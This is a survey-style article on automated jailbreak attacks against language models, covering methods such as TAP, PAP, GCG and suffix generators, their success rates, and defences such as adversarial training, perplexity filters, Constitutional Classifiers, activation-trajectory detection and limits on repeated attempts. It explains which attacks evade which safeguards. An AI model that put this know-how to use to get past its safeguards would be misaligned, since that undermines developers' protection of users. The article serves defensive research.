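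The newest model, Fable 5.1, appears to be the easiest to attack, but Franco used a newer attacking model for it than for the other two, which may account for some of the difference. The paper argues that a stronger attacker should have helped every type of attack equally, whereas success rates rose much more for PAP. But a PAP attempt depends entirely on how well the attacker writes one prompt, while TAP can make up for a poor first prompt with later ones, so a stronger attacker could plausibly help PAP more.

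The three models also differed in how often they gave no response. Fable 5 gave an empty response to 44% of TAP and PAP attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that got a response, TAP succeeded on 10.1% for Opus 4.8 and 9.7% for Fable 5. Franco concludes that the two are about equally easy to break by search when they respond. But an empty response still protects against misuse, and the requests Fable 5 responded to may have differed from those it didn't.

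Their weak topics had little overlap, so even models from one developer don't necessarily fail on the same requests. TAP and PAP together succeeded on 21.9% of attempts about exploit development against Opus 4.8, and on none against either Fable model. On psychological manipulation, Fable 5.1 had an attack success rate of 45.6%, the highest of any model on any topic. Franco picked these examples from 55 topics after seeing the results, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

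### Universal jailbreaks and single successes

Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks for Opus 4.8 or Fable 5, while Franco counted 1,315 harmful responses from Opus 4.8 and 620 from Fable 5. These results are compatible because the two studies measured different things. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing models with their developers, Davies describes a universal jailbreak as a recipe for consistently getting harmful information, as opposed to a single bad response. Franco's attacks could use a different prompt for every request, and one success was enough. Franco also covered a broader range of topics, and Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that adapt to the target.

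Generator studies usually count single successes too, so a generator could reach a high success rate at K = 100 without producing one universal jailbreak.

### No test of a learned suffix generator on a 2026 frontier system

None of these evaluations or the generator studies described earlier tested a learned suffix generator on a frontier system released in 2026, though such a test may exist elsewhere. Timm and colleagues excluded GCG and other iterative searches as too resource-intensive for their design. Their rules would allow a generator such as SALSA, because it works without access to the target's responses, but none of the techniques they describe is a generator of this kind.

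The newest closed model attacked in AmpleGCG-Plus and in Rajput and Subramanyam's study was GPT-4o, and their results can't be extended to current systems. Fang and colleagues ran the same 30 attacks on GPT-4o and on GPT-5.1, which is also no longer new, and found average success rates of 74.5% and 29.5%, respectively. Individual attacks differed so much from these averages that adjusting the older results for newer models' general resistance, even roughly, would be unreliable. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol", but this is the developer's own comparison and doesn't show how either model would respond to generated suffixes.

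Testing a current system would be informative even if every attempt failed, because 10,000 independent attempts without a success would mean that the average single-sample success rate is probably below about 0.03%, well under the 0.6% estimated for SALSA on GPT-4o.

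## Experiments in defence

A generator that writes thousands of attacks in minutes could be as useful to developers as to attackers. Developers can add its output to safety training or use it to test filters. They gain more if different attacks share a structure, because training a model against one generator should then also protect it against others.

### Safety training on generated attacks

In 2024, Paulus and colleagues tried a simple version of this on two open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. For each model, they generated 2,000 prompts with the AdvPrompter generator that attacked it best. They paired every prompt with a refusal and fine-tuned the model on the pairs. The table shows attack success on 104 validation requests and scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

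| Target model | Success, K = 1 | Success, K = 6 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, before | 43.3% | 81.8% | 47.1% |
| Vicuna-7B, after | 0.9% | 3.8% | 46.9% |
| Mistral-7B, before | 58.7% | 93.3% | 59.4% |
| Mistral-7B, after | 0.0% | 1.9% | 59.1% |

The training almost eliminated successful attacks, and the MMLU scores barely changed. But MMLU tests knowledge, so it wouldn't show whether a model had started to refuse harmless requests. The study's usual judge checked for refusal phrases, which the training had taught the models to write, but a response can contain such a phrase and still be harmful.

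Paulus and colleagues then trained the generator further against the fine-tuned models, which raised its success rate to roughly a third of its rate against the original models. Applied to the single-attempt rates in the table, that ratio would give about 14% on Vicuna-7B and 20% on Mistral-7B, compared with 0.9% and 0.0% before the further training. A defence tested only on fixed attacks can look stronger than it is, because real attackers can adapt to it.

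The experiment included no attacks from other generators or search methods, so the fine-tuned models may have learned little beyond recognising AdvPrompter's style of writing.

### Training attacker and defender in turn

More recent methods repeat the cycle many times. In AdvGRPO, introduced in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), one language model attacks another in multi-turn conversations. A judge scores how far each response meets a harmful objective. The attacker earns a reward for high scores and another for following its assigned strategy. The defender earns a reward for low scores and another for its responses to harmless requests. Without that second reward, the defender could get a perfect result by refusing everything. The program runs several conversations for each objective, compares the rewards within the group and alternates between training the attacker and the defender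 after a fixed number of steps.

CEMMA, from *Co-Evolutionary Multi-Modal Alignment via Structured Adversarial Evolution* (2026), applies a similar loop to models that accept images as well as text. In each round, an evolutionary search looks for attacks that work on the current defender. CEMMA adds them to an archive, pairs each one with a safe response and fine-tunes the defender on the archive and harmless data. Because the archive keeps attacks from earlier rounds, fixing one weakness should be less likely to reopen another.

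Both designs address the problem of a fixed attacker, but a defender can still overfit to the attacker it trains with. An informative test therefore uses an attack from outside the training loop.

Rajput and Subramanyam propose a loop for SALSA but do not test it. They would screen generated prompts for novelty and validity, relabel them against current models and add some of them to safety training. SALSA is less suited to repeated rounds than AdvPrompter because it learns from a fixed corpus instead of the target model's responses. After a round of safety training, it would keep sampling from the same distribution, even if few of its suffixes still worked. Rajput and Subramanyam expect SALSA to need new suffixes and retraining as models change.

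### Does the protection extend to other attacks?

Adversarial training protects a model only partly, judging by the earlier comparison of GCG, Best-of-N and INPAINTING, in which training against one kind of attack left the model open to another. Hu and colleagues argue that such training usually protects a model against small changes to the prompts in its training set but not against natural rewordings, such as a request put into the past tense.

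Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training, tries to cover both. It takes a harmful response y, has a diffusion language model write prompts x that could lead to it, and then looks for the change δ to the prompt's token vectors that does the most damage. For each prompt, training minimises

max over δ of [log p(y | x, δ) − log p(r | x, δ)],

where p is the target's probability of a response and r is a refusal. The expression is large when the harmful response is much more likely than the refusal. Sampling the prompts covers different ways of asking, and the search over δ covers the model's particular weaknesses around each one. An additional penalty discourages the model from changing its behaviour in ordinary conversations.

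Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts for each HarmBench training request and kept the 16 that drew the most harmful responses, 1,600 in total. They trained models on these prompts and tested them on different requests, from JailbreakBench, using GCG, PAIR, Best-of-N, INPAINTING and repeated unaltered requests. They report considerably greater robustness than with earlier training methods. INPAINTING also generated the training prompts, so the other four attacks are a better test of whether the protection generalises.

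They also prove a bound to explain why a generator should help. Suppose the loss always lies between −M and M, and the total variation distance between the diffusion model's distribution of prompts for a harmful response and the true distribution is, on average, at most ε. Then the average loss on the diffusion model's prompts differs from the average loss on real prompts by at most 2Mε.

The bound doesn't apply directly to the experiment, because the training used only the most effective prompts. If all 1,000 prompts for a request are different, a uniform distribution over the best 16 is at a distance of 0.984 from a uniform distribution over the full set. At ε = 0.984, the bound would allow almost any difference in loss. The argument about fidelity to ordinary text therefore does not justify selecting strong attacks, though doing so may well be good for training.

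### Perplexity filters

A filter can block a prompt before the model answers. One simple kind uses perplexity, which is higher the more a text surprises a language model. For a text of n tokens w₁ to wₙ, it is

exp[−(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | earlier tokens)].

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. Fluent text has low perplexity because the earlier words make the next one fairly predictable. GCG chooses tokens for their effect on the target, regardless of whether they follow from one another, so its suffixes have very high perplexity.

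Paulus and colleagues used Llama-2-7B to measure the perplexity of universal GCG suffixes for Vicuna-7B, and the average was about 91,000. Guessing uniformly among Llama-2's 32,000 tokens would give a perplexity of 32,000, so the model assigned the suffixes' tokens lower probabilities, on average, than uniform guessing would. A filter with a perplexity threshold of 1,000 would block nearly all such suffixes but let through AdvPrompter's, which averaged 12.

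Generators inherit this difference from their training data. AmpleGCG and SALSA imitate GCG suffixes, so a perplexity filter would probably catch many of their attacks. It would do much less against fluent prompts such as those from INPAINTING or VERA. In the filter test by Lochab and colleagues, VERA lost far fewer of its successes than GCG did. The filter can also flag unusual text that is harmless. Code, tables and languages that the model knows poorly can all have high perplexity, so a strict threshold would block some ordinary users.

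### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters based on content instead of style. Developers write a "constitution" listing permitted and forbidden kinds of content, then use it to generate training examples. One classifier checks the user's prompt and another checks the response as the model writes it. An output classifier has an advantage against generators because the harmful response can be the same whether the prompt contained gibberish or fluent English.

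The original system increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of production traffic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced both figures in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They first replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the response together with the prompt. They then added a less computationally demanding first stage that checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a larger classifier.

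In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe. It takes the activations that the protected model has already computed, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds the results to estimate the probability of harm. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

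Testers of each system looked for a single strategy to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the eight. To count, an answer had to meet at least half as many grading criteria as one from an unprotected model.

| System | Computing cost, older system = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Production traffic refused |
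|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, two classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final design needs much less computation than the older one. If the older design had the original system's 23% overhead, the final one would add about 0.8%. The final design refused 0.050% of requests, compared with 0.073% for Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design. This is a smaller improvement than their comparison with the 0.38% reported in 2025 suggests. These rates include any harmful requests that the filters were right to refuse, so the rates of false refusal may be lower.

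The improvement in security is less certain because successful attacks were rare. If the final system were exactly as vulnerable per attempt as the older one, a result at least this favourable would occur about 15% of the time. The questions, the payments to testers and the protected models also changed between some tests. In an estimated 1,736 hours of effort, nobody in the main tests of the final system found a strategy that worked on all eight questions. The two-stage version had passed the same test, but experts outside the bounty programme later broke it with substantial effort and automated tools.

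The testers could adapt to the filters, which makes these results more persuasive than a test on saved attacks. The best probe alone had an attack success rate of about 1.4% on about 7,000 saved exchanges. But the testers succeeded only if one strategy worked on most of the questions, a much stricter standard than the single successes that generator studies count. The tests also covered only weapons of mass destruction, so they don't show how well the classifiers would protect against the wider range of requests in AdvBench.

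### Detection from a prompt's path through the model

In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), a method that looks for jailbreaks in the target model's internal activations. They suggest that harmless prompts stay close to one another as they pass through the model's layers, whereas a jailbreak tends to start near harmful requests and move towards harmless ones in later layers, where the model comes to treat it as acceptable.

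To measure this, MTK stores the activations of 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts. For a new prompt, it takes the activation at the last token in each layer and ranks all 1,600 stored prompts by their distance from it. It averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless prompts. If the ten closest prompts are all harmless, their ranks are 1 to 10 and the average is 5.5. If 30 harmful prompts are closer than any harmless one, the average is at least 35.5. The list of averages, one for each layer, is the prompt's trajectory.

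An anomaly detector learns what trajectories of harmless prompts look like, without needing examples of jailbreaks, and scores how unusual each new trajectory is. MTK flags the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold, which the defender sets by choosing what share of harmless prompts to flag by mistake.

Across four open models and ten attacks, a jailbreak had a higher anomaly score than a harmless prompt about 94% of the time. MTK beat the seven other detectors in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and attack. None of the ten attacks is a learned suffix generator like SALSA. The next table gives the results for GCG attacks at different false-alarm rates.

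| Harmless prompts flagged | GCG attacks detected |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 19% |
| 1% | 74% |
| 2.5% | 90% |
| 5% | 93% |
| 10% | 95% |

Most of the main results use a 5% false-positive rate, a hundred times the refusal rate of the final Constitutional Classifiers system. If one prompt in a thousand were a jailbreak, only about 2% of the prompts MTK flagged at this rate would be real attacks. At 0.1%, a more practical rate for a public service, MTK would miss four in five GCG attacks.

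Zhang and colleagues also tested harmless prompts that contain alarming words. MTK flagged 2% of them, compared with 55% for SelfDefend, which uses another language model to inspect the prompt. But MTK's stored harmless prompts included 200 from OR-Bench, the collection that also supplied these test prompts. When SelfDefend received similar examples, its false alarm rate fell to 26%.

A similar overlap affects the jailbreaks, because AdvBench supplied both some of the stored harmful prompts and the requests behind every test attack. The paper states that the two sets came from different datasets, but its own description contradicts this. The overlap may not matter much, because in a separate test on Llama-2-7B, reference sets with harmful prompts from another dataset, SafeRLHF, performed about as well on average as sets that used AdvBench.

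Zhang and colleagues tested adaptive attackers by giving them full knowledge of the detector and modifying GCG to work against it. In their main comparison on Llama-2-7B, the attack had a 72% success rate and MTK detected 76% of the prompts. They multiplied 72% by the 24% that escaped detection to get an overall success rate of 17%. The same calculation gives 13% on Vicuna-7B. With four other detectors, the overall rate averaged 60% on Llama-2-7B and 88% on Vicuna-7B. Multiplying is accurate only if the prompts that escape detection succeed as often as the others.

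MTK also had a reported average detection rate of 85% over 27 versions of the adaptive attack on Llama-2-7B. It detected every prompt from the six versions that never produced a jailbreak, and averaged 81% over the other 21. All the adaptive attacks were based on GCG, so the results don't show how MTK would do against a generator trained to evade it.

MTK's results don't show that successful attacks lie on a common manifold. The detector flags departures from harmless prompts, and ten unrelated attacks could each depart in a different way. Zhang and colleagues assume that the activations lie on a low-dimensional manifold, but ranking neighbours doesn't require the points to lie on one.

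### Limits on repeated attempts

A service can also count how often someone tries. This matters for generators because many of them depend on large budgets. Rajput and Subramanyam needed 100 attempts per request to raise SALSA's success on Llama-2-13b-chat from 5% to 96%. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the budget formula gives

1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 23%

for a limit of five attempts.

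At that limit, SALSA would do only about as well as a single GCG suffix, so the attacker would lose most of the benefit of fast sampling and might do better with a slow search for each request. A limit would also hinder generators that learn from the target's answers, such as VERA, which may try hundreds of prompts before one works. It would not hinder the training of SALSA or AmpleGCG, whose training data come from open models.

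Limits on the number of attempts work best when combined with a filter. If a filter stopped 90% of otherwise successful attempts, the chance of success per attempt would fall from 5% to 0.5%. An attacker would still have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts, but only a 2.5% chance in five. A limit achieves little when each attempt is likely to succeed. AdvPrompter succeeded on 54% of requests to Mistral-7B at the first try, and at that rate five independent attempts would have a 98% chance of at least one success.

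To limit repeated attempts, a service has to recognise them. This is easier with suffix attacks, which leave the request unchanged, than with generators that rewrite it. The service must also connect attempts from different accounts. A simpler rule would count all of a user's requests that a filter flags, whatever their content, but its effect on ordinary users would depend on how often the filter flags harmless requests.

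If a service suspends accounts after five flags and has a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, someone who sends 1,000 harmless requests has about one chance in 6,000 of being suspended. At a rate of 5%, the same person would get 50 flags on average and would almost certainly be suspended. These figures assume that false alarms are spread evenly across users, but a chemist who asks about toxic compounds every day would probably get many more than the average user.
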